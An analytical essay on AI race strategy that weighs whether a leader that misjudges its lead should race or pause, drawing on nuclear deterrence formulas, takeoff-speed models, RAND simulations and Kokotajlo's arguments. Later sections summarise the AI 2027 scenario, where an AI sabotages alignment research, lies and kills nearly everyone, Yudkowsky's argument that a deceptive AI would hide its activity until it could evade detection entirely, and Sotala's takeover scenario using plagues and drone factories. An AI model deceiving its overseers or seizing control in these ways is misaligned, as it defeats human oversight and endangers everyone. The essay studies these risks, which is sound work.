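A formula for nuclear standoffs in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* shows how much this doubt is worth. Leaving aside the costs that an attacker pays in any case, a first strike breaks even when:

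Value of winning = D × (1 − π) / π

Here π is the probability that the strike succeeds, and D is the damage the attacker suffers if it fails. For a strike with even odds to be worthwhile, winning has to be worth as much as avoiding a nuclear war, but that falls to a nineteenth as much when the chance of success is 95 percent. AI could therefore weaken deterrence well before it made a first strike safe, especially if a government thought losing the AI race would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war.

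Aschenbrenner expects AI to overcome the practical obstacles. He imagines sensors that can find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones that sabotage nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors for every missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* adds that military progress has always been slow enough for rivals to protect their second strike in time, whereas a country that automated its military research might leap years or decades ahead.

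Winter-Levy accepts part of this. He thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, and that a fast takeoff could open dangerous "windows of vulnerability". A rival might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing satellite images it already collected, but it would notice an ocean full of new sensors and have time to respond. He also expects armed forces to take much longer to test and adopt a new capability than AI takes to produce it.

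Even a successful first strike might not bring political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had nuclear weapons, and that it lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, distinguish between deterring a rival and compelling it to act, and argue that nuclear superiority is much less useful than its advocates think.

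A leader that visibly widens its lead to make itself secure may provoke an attack if it still falls short of dominance. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that countries might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from acquiring AI that they believe threatens their survival. Aschenbrenner also expects strong incentives to attack first, at least early on.

### Factories, armies and stolen models

Economic dominance is likely to take longer than a breakthrough in software. Aschenbrenner thinks that AI and robotics could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within at most a decade. Suppose two equally large economies are each growing 3 percent a year. The leader's growth jumps to 30 percent, and the follower's does the same six months later. The leader's economy ends up only about 12 percent larger, or about 59 percent larger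 with a two-year lead. Growth alone would make the leader dominant only if its lead were much longer or its rival could not start a boom of its own.

Cheaper weapons could make an AI lead decisive sooner. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. The leader could then build the means for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures. The decisive advantage would come from faster production, but the leader would have to keep its AI lead for years.

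Anthropic expects armed forces to put some new AI capabilities into use within weeks. Ding, who has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, expects this to take far longer. Electricity took decades to transform armies, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. One reader of Ding's newsletter replied that Ding hardly considers recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic's timetable is most plausible for software. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025, and they didn't need to build a factory to do it. This suggests a lead of a few months would matter soonest in hacking, although Firefox's developers used the model for defence.

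Theft could erase any of these advantages. Aschenbrenner expects American algorithms to become worth as much as a tenfold or even hundredfold increase in computing power, but says someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long call. A rival that stole a finished model would not need to train its own. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where a company at level five could withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. Reaching the upper levels would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

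If a rival can copy each new model soon after the leader trains it, racing moves both sides forward and adds little to the lead. An undetected theft would also make the leader overestimate its lead. Aschenbrenner therefore treats better security at AI companies as the most urgent step in keeping the American lead.

### How large a gap would be decisive

*Against racing to AGI* questions whether a lead of one step in capability would be enough for dominance. A country might need AI at level 30 while its rival is at level 15, and catching up may be easier than moving ahead. Estimates of the necessary lead vary mainly because people disagree about what would slow the leader down.

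| Source | Gap that would be decisive | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | One to three years, or months in a rapid takeoff | AI compresses decades of military progress, or produces weapons that need little manufacturing |
| Anthropic | 12 to 24 months for a commanding lead, but no final victory | An advantage in chips compounds, and the competition has no finish line |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Possibly many levels of capability | A rival slightly behind could still defend itself |
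| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | No fixed length | The leader must outpace countermeasures and be almost certain of removing the second strike |
| Ding | No figure | Armies and economies take decades to absorb such technologies |

Anthropic puts the United States' lead at several months, which would be decisive only under Aschenbrenner's assumptions about a rapid takeoff. A leader might still have reason to guard a lead that small. If takeoff begins later, its lead at that time will matter, and if it gives up three months today, that lead may be three months shorter. The argument is weaker if the leader can regain the time, for example by restricting its rival's access to chips.

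## The case that speed makes racing the costlier mistake

A leader that underestimates its lead and races gains little, because it would probably have stayed ahead anyway, and it gives up safety work that it had time to do. People who think this is the worse mistake argue that a faster takeoff makes it more harmful, because there is less time to find the faults in one AI system before a stronger one replaces it.

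### When a small lead decides everything

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander argues that electricity, cars and computers made some inventors and founders rich but left the balance of power much the same, and every developed country now has all three. If AI is like them, a country two years behind will just have slightly worse AI. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or did not. Alexander thinks AI would resemble them only in a very fast takeoff, in which a system crosses some threshold and then improves itself almost without limit. In that case, China could go from being six months ahead to having starships overnight.

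If takeoff is fast enough for a six-month lead to decide everything, developers won't have time to fix their mistakes. They would normally debug a system at one level before building the next, but this system would rewrite its own code many times in a night and jump from level N to level N + 1,000,000. Alexander sees no way that it would still be doing what its makers wanted. People who believe a six-month lead is decisive therefore have a strong reason to worry about alignment, while those who find such a takeoff absurd have little reason to call AI a race.

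The argument leaves out intermediate takeoffs, which last months and allow some debugging. If capability doubles every year, a tenfold gap requires a 40-month lead, and researchers have 12 months with a system before one twice as capable replaces it. If capability doubles every month, the same gap requires a lead of only 3.3 months, and researchers have one month with each system. Faster growth makes a small lead more valuable and shortens the time for debugging by the same factor, so Alexander's point applies more strongly the faster the takeoff is.

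*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly argues that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers can use the AI at each level of capability for only half as long, so they make less safety progress before reaching the next level. Racing also wastes some completed safety research, because much of it tests for dangerous behaviour, and a developer that will not stop has little use for a bad result.

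Supporters of racing can answer that slowing down would delay safety work too, because alignment research needs the most capable models, both to study and to do the research. But a slower developer still gets those models eventually, and has longer to work with each one. Some precautions also depend more on people than on models. Legislatures need time to pass laws, and governments need time to negotiate, however good the AI is.

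Speed also reduces the value of winning. Rapid progress could put a country far ahead, but the country gains a decisive strategic advantage only if someone in it controls the winning AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think an intelligence explosion would make loss of control more likely.

### What a month of delay is worth

Gan turns this reasoning into a model with two sources of danger. A capable model could cause a catastrophe for as long as it stays in use, and Gan calls this danger state hazard. Each gain in capability adds step hazard, because developers do not yet understand how the more powerful system will behave. Safety knowledge, which builds up with calendar time, reduces both:

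Monthly hazard = (h + k × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard at the current level of capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If the monthly hazards sum to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

A developer that slows down reaches each level with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the danger of that level.

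The main scenario's 18-month takeoff and 75 percent risk of catastrophe at full speed come from the worked example in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Gan assumes that half the hazard comes from each source and that three quarters of the total falls in the last three months, so a month in that period is, on average, about 15 times as dangerous as an earlier one. All of these numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates.

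The table shows the results when developers go through the same dangers at different speeds.

| Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 14.6 months | 81% |
| 18 months | 75% |
| 30 months | 47% |
| 55 months | 12% |
| 69 months | 6% |

At full speed, one more month of delay lowers the total hazard by about 0.083, reducing the probability from 75 to about 73 percent. When takeoff already lasts 69 months, another month lowers the hazard by only 0.0025. A month that a leader gives up needlessly at full speed would therefore have lowered the hazard 33 times as much. The equations give the same result whether progress is fast because developers use more computing power or because the research is easier.

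That result depends on the dangers staying the same while the speed changes. When Gan instead adjusts the model so that takeoffs of different lengths each carry a 75 percent risk at full speed, the result reverses. In an 18-month takeoff, the knowledge gained in a month of delay removes 0.108 of hazard and the extra exposure adds 0.026. In a nine-month takeoff, the knowledge removes 0.110 but the exposure adds 0.064, because the same danger is concentrated in half the time. A month of delay therefore reduces hazard by little more than half as much in the faster takeoff.

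A fast takeoff makes racing a worse mistake only if it raises the total danger, rather than packing the same danger into fewer months. It seems more natural to assume that it raises the total, since developers who reach the same systems with less safety knowledge should face more danger overall. But nobody has data that could settle the question.

The value of delay also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. Gan repeats the analysis with a 25 percent risk at full speed, the probability one forecasting group gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. A month of delay then lowers the probability of catastrophe by a little over one percentage point, compared with about two in the main scenario. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent. At 5 percent, a month of delay lowers the probability by about 0.3 points, and a fairly modest fear of losing to China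 could outweigh that benefit.

### When delay adds risk

Delay helps in this model only because it gives researchers time to learn. If they learned nothing, a slower developer would be exposed to danger for longer, and its risk would rise.

Timing matters as well. A developer that stops training stronger models avoids step hazard, but its latest model is still in use. At the usual rate of safety research, Gan's equations imply that stopping lowers the total risk only if:

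Current monthly state hazard < 0.086 × hazard still ahead

The 0.086 is the safety knowledge gained each month. At the start of the 18-month takeoff, the left side is about 0.002 and the right side about 0.12, so stopping helps a great deal. With three months to go, the figures are 0.05 and 0.09, and stopping still helps. With one month to go, they are 0.18 and 0.06, and stopping makes a catastrophe more likely. The change from helping to harming comes about two months before the end. The model also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does, which makes finishing quickly more attractive near the end.

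The AI Futures Project wants the opposite timing, with the greatest slowdown towards the end of an intelligence explosion, when the danger is greatest and AI can help most with safety research. Gan's model differs because it assumes that the dangerous system stays in use during the stop and that researchers learn at the same rate however capable their AI is. If a developer can take the system out of use, or if better AI greatly speeds up safety research, a late stop can be well worth it. A leader that discovers late that it has more time than it thought may therefore need to go back to an older model as well as stop building new ones.

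### How the lead changes the choice

A leader also has to consider what its rival will do. *Against racing to AGI* compares the possible outcomes for two powers, starting from the view of people who favour racing and then revising it. The numbers only rank the outcomes in the order a country should prefer them, and the size of the gap between two numbers means little.

| Value to one country | It races alone | Both hold back | Both race | Only its rival races |
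|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Counting the dangers of a race | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also doubting that the winner dominates | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Also counting the gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the bottom row, a country does best by holding back if its rival does too, so the problem is whether each can trust the other to hold back.

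If the rival races, racing still beats holding back in every row, with a payoff of 1 or 2 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They note that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, a possibility their numbers leave out. If including it lowered the payoff of a race between both countries below zero, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

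The matrix treats the two countries as equals, so the size of a lead plays no part in it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the lead in a model of a moratorium on superintelligence. Each of two states either pauses, which makes its system safe, or races. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe, both states lose C.

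In the version where the winner takes everything (W = 1) and the stronger state is fairly sure to win, the leader should pause even against a racing rival if:

C ≥ 19.7 × p − 1

Here p is the probability that the leader would lose if both raced. For two equal states, p is 50 percent, so a catastrophe has to be at least 8.9 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader is ahead by 0.2 on the model's capability scale, p falls to 12 percent and the threshold falls to about 1.4 times.

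Suppose a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good. A state that is ahead by 0.2 should pause, but if it wrongly believes it is level with a racing rival, it will race. Pausing would have reduced its chance of winning from 88 to 62 percent, but also the probability of catastrophe from 15 to about 6 percent. The rival might even have paused too, because with these numbers the follower does better to pause once the leader has. It has little chance of catching up, and a catastrophe would hurt it too.

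If a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good, the leader should still pause, but the follower should race to overtake it, which Roussel and colleagues call subversion. When the two states are close in the race and consider the danger small, both race.

The model supports the claim that underestimating a lead is a serious mistake, but it is less informative about speed. It treats the race as a single decision, with no passage of time and no uncertainty about the size of the gap. Faster takeoff could increase W, which partly reflects how quickly a win becomes a military advantage. That would raise the threshold for pausing and strengthen the case for racing, unless speed also made a catastrophe more likely or more severe.

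### A two-month lead in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, depicts a choice between racing and pausing. In September 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, has an AI called Agent-4 that makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging alignment research. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, and scans suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover more than its work requires. The safety team wants to stop using it until they understand these results. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that a pause could give China the lead.

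In one of the story's two endings, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own goals. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. The Americans refuse because they are winning. December is probably the last month when people could have regained control, and in 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

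In the other version, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops the copies of Agent-4 from sharing their memory and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. The first replacement is safer but weaker, speeding up AI research 20-fold compared with Agent-4's 70-fold. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead. But the US government has moved the computing power of other American companies to OpenBrain, giving it five times as much as DeepCent. By February OpenBrain has an aligned system and is ahead again.

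The committee knows that DeepCent is two months behind, but the supporters of racing underestimate what OpenBrain can do with that lead. Two months turns out to be enough for an investigation to expose Agent-4, though they treat it as too little time to investigate. They also give little weight to the extra computing power, which the government had already planned to use if the lead came under threat. Continuing to race adds only a month to a lead that OpenBrain can no longer use safely.

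Fast progress makes both delaying and racing more consequential. When each week brings a year's worth of progress at the ordinary pace, a two-month delay gives up almost nine years' worth. But two months of racing takes OpenBrain just as far beyond a system it already has reason to distrust.

The story is limited as evidence because its writers decided that Agent-4 was misaligned. If it had been trustworthy, OpenBrain would have given up its lead over a false alarm, and might not have recovered without the extra computing power. The writers say in *AI 2027* that they were trying to predict accurately and were not recommending a course of action. One of them, Larsen, has since recommended a much slower course. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen's hope that development will take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", under a verified agreement between the United States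 and China.

A company acting alone could have less time than OpenBrain. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes the story so that two American competitors are only one month behind the leader. If the leader stopped for two months, both could then pass it, unless the government slowed them down too.

### If a reckless rival would win anyway

The main reply is that a leader's restraint may achieve nothing. If a less careful rival builds the same system a few months later, the world faces the same danger or a greater one.

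Whether that is right depends on how likely the rival is to overtake, and how much more dangerous it would be. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if the leader races, b the risk if it pauses and still finishes first, and c the risk if the rival overtakes it. Pausing lowers the overall risk if the probability that it lets the rival overtake is less than:

(a − b) / (c − b)

The AI Futures Project's figures for the risk of catastrophe are 75 percent for racing and 40 percent for careful regulation within the American lead. On these figures, even if a win by the rival meant certain catastrophe, pausing would lower the risk as long as the rival's chance of overtaking was below 58 percent. In Gan's less dangerous case, the risks are 25 and 10 percent, and the limit falls to 17 percent. If the rival is no more dangerous than a leader that races, pausing lowers the risk unless the rival is certain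 to overtake. These limits count only the risk of catastrophe, and people who would regard a Chinese victory as a disaster in itself would accept only a smaller chance of the rival overtaking.

A leader that underestimates its lead also overestimates the chance that its rival will overtake it. If it is nine months ahead and pauses for six, a rival that keeps its pace will not catch up. The reply is therefore stronger when the lead really is short than when the leader has underestimated it.

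The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. The group also suggests that slowing down while quickly improving security might leave the United States further ahead by the time AI becomes superhuman, because the strongest models would be harder for China to steal.

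Restraint achieves nothing only if the leader's own work also adds nothing to the danger. Gan assumes that it does add to the danger, because any of the three developers can cause a catastrophe and their hazards add up. If one developer almost stops capability research, the others respond by cutting the share of their computing power that goes to it from 50 to 35 percent, and the overall risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. Without that response, the risk would still fall to about 61 percent, though this is a much smaller reduction than slowing all three would achieve. The reduction would largely disappear if the danger came only from whichever developer first reached some critical level.

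The case for racing also requires that the rival's speed not depend much on what the leader does. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race, because they have less to fear and because it can still offer cooperation or threaten retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But a rival may also see the leader's restraint as an opportunity. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three companies makes the others speed up if the prize for leading is worth less than three times what each company keeps regardless of who leads. If the prize is worth more than that, they slow down too.

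Finally, the leader has to be better at making AI safe than its rival, even while racing. Alexander accepts that if some developers knew how to align AI, everyone else should want them to finish first. But this gives a developer a reason to race only if it already has a working method. A developer still looking for one may skip the research needed to find it, and so lose its advantage over a reckless rival.

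## Whether a slow takeoff lets a leader correct the mistake

A leader that misjudges its lead may still avoid the consequences if it notices the mistake and changes course soon enough. The time this takes, called the correction time, has two parts. The detection lag lasts from the mistake until the leader notices it, and the response lag lasts from then until the leader's new decisions take effect. Many people expect a slow takeoff to leave enough time for both.

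### Why a slow takeoff might give enough warning

Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which he and Yudkowsky debated in 2021, makes the best-known case for a gradual takeoff. Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great. If that is right, a developer that falls one step behind still has nearly everything the new leader has, and losing first place for a while would do it little harm.

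The essay calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent today, so governments would notice well before the most powerful systems arrived. Christiano expects strange things to be happening already by then and most people to be alarmed.

A slow takeoff could also let people experiment with weaker AI before it became capable of causing an existential catastrophe, according to one argument in *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*. A leader that raced because it underestimated its lead might discover flaws while its systems were still too weak to do irreparable harm. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* suggests that a gradual takeoff starting soon may be the safest route, and its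 writers found the case for this stronger than they had expected.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give a different reason to expect more time. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the pace of this transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI improves. For example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but each drug must still go through years of clinical trials. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this outlook earlier in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which counts even electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

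If they are right, a leader that loses its place has time to recover, because the new leader needs years to turn better AI into a stronger economy or army. Yet the same obstacles could delay the old leader's response, since a government that takes years to adopt a new technology may also take years to change a policy based on a wrong estimate. The delay also doesn't protect against harm that doesn't depend on slow institutions, such as a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

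This argument is hard to reconcile with Christiano's. Christiano counts on early AI systems to have large and visible economic effects, while Kapoor and colleagues expect such effects to lag behind capability. If the lag is long, AI could improve enormously inside a few companies while growth figures barely moved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who has long warned of a fast takeoff, expects something like this. He thinks economic growth will stay at about 5 percent a year until a superintelligence suddenly kills everyone. He argues that people can already design a vaccine in a day and the remaining delay is bureaucratic, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect the economy.

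A leader should therefore not rely on signs in the economy for a warning. Kapoor and colleagues plan to look for recursive self-improvement directly by frequently testing whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research. In their first results, the agents could not, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

### How much ground a leader can afford to lose

A correction is safe if the leader loses little ground during the correction time and can win it back. If the leader has stopped and its rival has not, the leader loses ground by as much as the rival's capability grows. The table shows the factor by which that capability grows.

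| Correction time | Doubling every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.19 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.41 | 2 | 8 | 64 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 64 | 4,096 |

A leader that can tolerate a doubling of its rival's capability has to correct its mistake within one doubling time, which is a year in the slowest case in the table and a month in the fastest.

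A rival overtakes a leader that has stopped whenever the leader takes longer to correct its mistake than its true lead, no matter how fast capability grows. A slow takeoff only makes the resulting capability gap smaller.

The slower takeoff also leaves more time to recover. A leader that restarts three months behind and then moves 25 percent faster than its rival needs a year to catch up. A ten-year takeoff leaves enough time for that, but a ten-month takeoff would end before the leader caught up.

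A fast takeoff may shorten the correction time, because a rapidly improving rival may reveal its progress sooner. But most of the response does not speed up in the same way, since officials still have to meet, legislatures have to vote, and builders have to connect data centres to the grid.

### Whether a short lead could be decisive anyway

Extra time helps little if a rival can turn a brief advantage into permanent dominance. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that this could happen even in a soft (or slow) takeoff, reasoning that a decisive lead would shrink from 30 years in the industrial era to between 0.3 and 3 years. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 percent or more.

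Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the usual objection that one project cannot out-innovate the rest of the world. In this model, each project makes discoveries and either publishes them or keeps them secret, and it can use its own secrets as well as everything anyone has published. The project with the most secrets therefore has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers far more in total.

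This works only if a project can keep its secrets long enough. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the pace of research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb. Kokotajlo also thought a project could go for years without selling its discoveries, since Google's DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing about a billion dollars a year. England tried to keep its early industrial technology at home but failed because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. However, secrets can leak from many more places in an entire economy than in one company.

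Kokotajlo imagined the leading AI companies going quiet, with the front-runner a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months, which the article equates with 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That range is too high, because six months at 10 to 100 times the industrial-era speed equals 5 to 50 years. So even on Kokotajlo's assumptions, a six-month lead would match a 30-year lead, and be decisive, only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast.

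### Leads in ideas and leads in time

Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument for a more basic reason, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. In the comparison with two cars on a motorway ramp, the growing distance represents the leader's extra ideas, and the constant three-second gap represents its lead in time. But the gap stays constant only if each car accelerates under its own power.

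AI projects share much of their progress. Suppose the leading project makes 10 percent of its new discoveries itself and takes the other 90 percent from public research. Most of its acceleration then comes from research that speeds up its rival equally. The leader's advantage in capability still grows a little, but its lead in time shrinks sharply, because the rival is advancing ever faster and needs less time to reach the leader's current level.

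Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas that the follower lacks. If the follower gains 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If faster public research lets it gain 300 a year, it is less than four months behind. To stay three years ahead, the leader would then need 900 secret ideas. Kokotajlo concludes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as extending a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

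The shorter lead might still be just as useful. One commenter asked whether dominance depends on the number of extra ideas rather than on time, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. If so, 90 secret ideas would give the leader the same power before and after the acceleration, and faster progress would bring it closer to dominance only if the number of secret ideas also grew.

Shared progress therefore weakens the claim that speed makes a mistake more serious. The formula for the capability gap assumes that a lead stays the same length in time as takeoff speeds up, which is realistic only if developers make most of their progress separately. Suppose two developers are level, and one stops for six months while the other's capability doubles every month. The first ends up behind by a factor of 64. But if 90 percent of those six doublings come from public ideas, the first developer can use those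 ideas too once it has trained a new model. Only 0.6 of a doubling, or a factor of about 1.5, comes from ideas it has to rediscover. This holds only while researchers keep publishing, and companies have more reason to stop publishing as their discoveries become more valuable.

Kokotajlo still argues that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive in a soft takeoff, and that leads of this length are reasonably common. But Kokotajlo has given up the original argument's claim that a project had a fair chance of keeping such a lead for several years.

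A very concentrated takeoff might still produce a dominant project. Kokotajlo thinks one company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough. Christiano accepts that a major country could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this could take less time as progress accelerates. He doubts that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company would not have to fight its government, because lobbying and activism backed by advanced technology could give the company control of it.

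Secrets might also become easier to keep, because spying depends partly on people gaining trust and rising through an organisation, and AI may not speed that up as much as it speeds up research. Kokotajlo agrees that this would help a leader but does not know whether it would outweigh the effect of shared progress. If a leader has fallen behind, how much its rival has learned in secret matters more than how many months the leader has lost.

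### When a lead pays for its own growth

A rival can become impossible to catch even if it keeps few secrets. RAND calls this a decisive economic advantage, which exists when AI capability, AI use and investment reinforce one another so strongly that an early lead keeps growing until the follower cannot restore the balance soon enough to matter.

The process can start with ordinary commercial success. Better AI attracts more use, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. The extra income pays for chips and data centres, which allow still more use. Copying and competition work against all this by helping the follower to catch up. When hardware is plentiful and AI does not improve itself, the lead grows if:

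Learning × adoption > quality catch-up × use catch-up

Learning is how strongly a gap in use widens the gap in quality, and adoption is how strongly a gap in quality widens the gap in use. The lead grows if learning times adoption is greater than the product of the rates at which the two gaps would close by themselves. If each gap would close at 20 percent a year, that product is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If learning and adoption are each 0.3, they multiply to 0.09, so the lead grows. If they are each 0.1, they multiply to 0.01, and the lead fades.

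Scarce hardware slows this process but can give the richer side another advantage. If one country has 100 times another's income and spends a tenth of it on AI hardware, its hardware spending in one year equals the poorer country's total output over ten years.

RAND ran 4,000 simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and in about a fifth the two sides were on course to converge. About 96 percent of the simulations with a hundredfold gap involved self-reinforcing AI progress. These shares are not forecasts, because they depend on the range of assumptions RAND chose. It drew the strength of the feedback evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, where any number above zero means that a lead in quality adds to its own growth, so about five in eight simulations assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start.

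Slow investment lowered the share of simulations that reached a hundredfold gap from about 54 to 47 percent, but the share that converged stayed at about a fifth. RAND concludes that slow investment makes the period for action "longer in calendar time but not necessarily more forgiving in strategic terms", since the leader can use the extra time to strengthen its position while the follower responds.

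RAND also tested whether the follower could recover once the leader's income was five times its own. In the strongest response, the follower restricted the leader's access to advanced chips and slowed the leader's construction of new hardware. This response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases where the gap came from use and investment, although there were only about 80 such cases. It succeeded in only 12 percent of cases where AI progress accelerated further AI progress. Acting earlier raised that rate to about a quarter.

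The self-reinforcing cases took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, but even at that slow pace the follower could rarely stop it. A former leader trying to regain its place therefore needs to know what is driving its rival's growth as well as how fast the rival is growing. These results apply to a leader that slows too much, but they do not help to judge the danger of racing, because RAND assumes that everyone's AI systems work reliably and stay under control.

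### Winning back lost ground

In a slow takeoff, a leader that has overestimated its lead has more chances to discover the mistake, because its rivals release more models, publish more research and buy more equipment before anything decisive happens. But a slow takeoff is also likely to involve more rivals, and the leader's safety margin depends on the closest of them. If the leader has five rivals and an independent 10 percent chance of seriously underestimating each one, it has a 41 percent chance of seriously underestimating at least one.

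A slower takeoff also allows more time for theft. If a project has a 20 percent chance each year of losing its most important secrets, it has a 17 percent chance of losing them during a ten-month takeoff and an 89 percent chance over ten years. But a leader that has fallen behind can also benefit from the new front-runner's leaks.

Rivals that are behind could also pool their research and withhold it from whoever is in front. Kokotajlo doubts that such coalitions would be as effective as a trade embargo, because AI progress depends more on a few talented people talking face to face. Changes in technology might help a former leader more. By 1860, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete. A developer that has fallen behind with one kind of AI might likewise start nearly level with its rivals on the next, if it still has the people and computing power to build it.

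Keeping that computing power requires planning years ahead. RAND cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. If a leader cancels such projects because it thinks it is far ahead, the resulting shortage may not appear until long after it has discovered its mistake, and money cannot quickly fix the shortage then. A leader that stops training new models but keeps building can resume training as soon as it needs to. Rushing to build because a rival wrongly seems close also has lasting effects, since the leader may be left with expensive facilities and investors who want them used.

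In a slow takeoff, a leader that overestimates its lead can often correct the mistake, particularly if it is a country, which can shift computing power between companies or restrict a rival's supplies. A company has fewer ways to go faster than its competitors. If its customers and best researchers leave during a pause, it may not be able to return to its old speed.

### Recalling an unsafe system

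Underestimating a lead looks easier to correct, because the leader still has the time it failed to use. Suppose a leader is nine months ahead but believes it is three months ahead, so it moves on after two months of testing. If it learns its real lead six months later, it is still seven months ahead and can stop to do the safety work it skipped.

By then, however, the developer's AI is ahead of its safety research by half a doubling if capability doubles every year, and by six doublings if it doubles every month. Most of the skipped research would probably still apply to the newer systems in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the developer might have to study a kind of AI that did not exist when it made the mistake.

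The leader also has to undo whatever its systems have already done. It can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but it can't recall every copy of a model that others have stolen or downloaded. Even a model under its control may be hard to withdraw after several years, once hospitals, banks and power companies depend on it. So although a slow takeoff gives people more time to find a system's faults, it also lets them become more dependent on that system.

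Gradual progress can also weaken caution. *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* compares a fast takeoff to the first use of a nuclear bomb or a particle collider, where there is a clear point at which to stop and consider the danger. People would probably halt such a project if the danger were credible and easy to explain, though the essay presents this as a guess based on very few examples. In a slow takeoff, researchers may take one small step after another without weighing the risk each time. The problem the essay describes fits a leader that underestimates its lead, because the rival's apparent closeness seems to justify a slightly shorter test at every step.

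Yudkowsky argues that weaker systems might not reveal the danger. An AI that could hide 95 percent of its activity from its developers would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, since they would probably catch it. It would act only when it could hide everything. The developers would see no small rebellion before the large one, and might take the AI's good behaviour as a sign that it was safe. This objection applies only to an AI that is already planning to deceive people. Weaker systems that plan deception badly, or fail in more ordinary ways, could still give useful warnings.

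A dangerous system also wouldn't have to be far more intelligent than people in every respect. Sotala imagines an AI that is good enough at biological warfare to overcome human defences, and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases deadly plagues, then uses legally bought drone factories to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. Defenders have to stop every attack because a single success is enough for the attacker.

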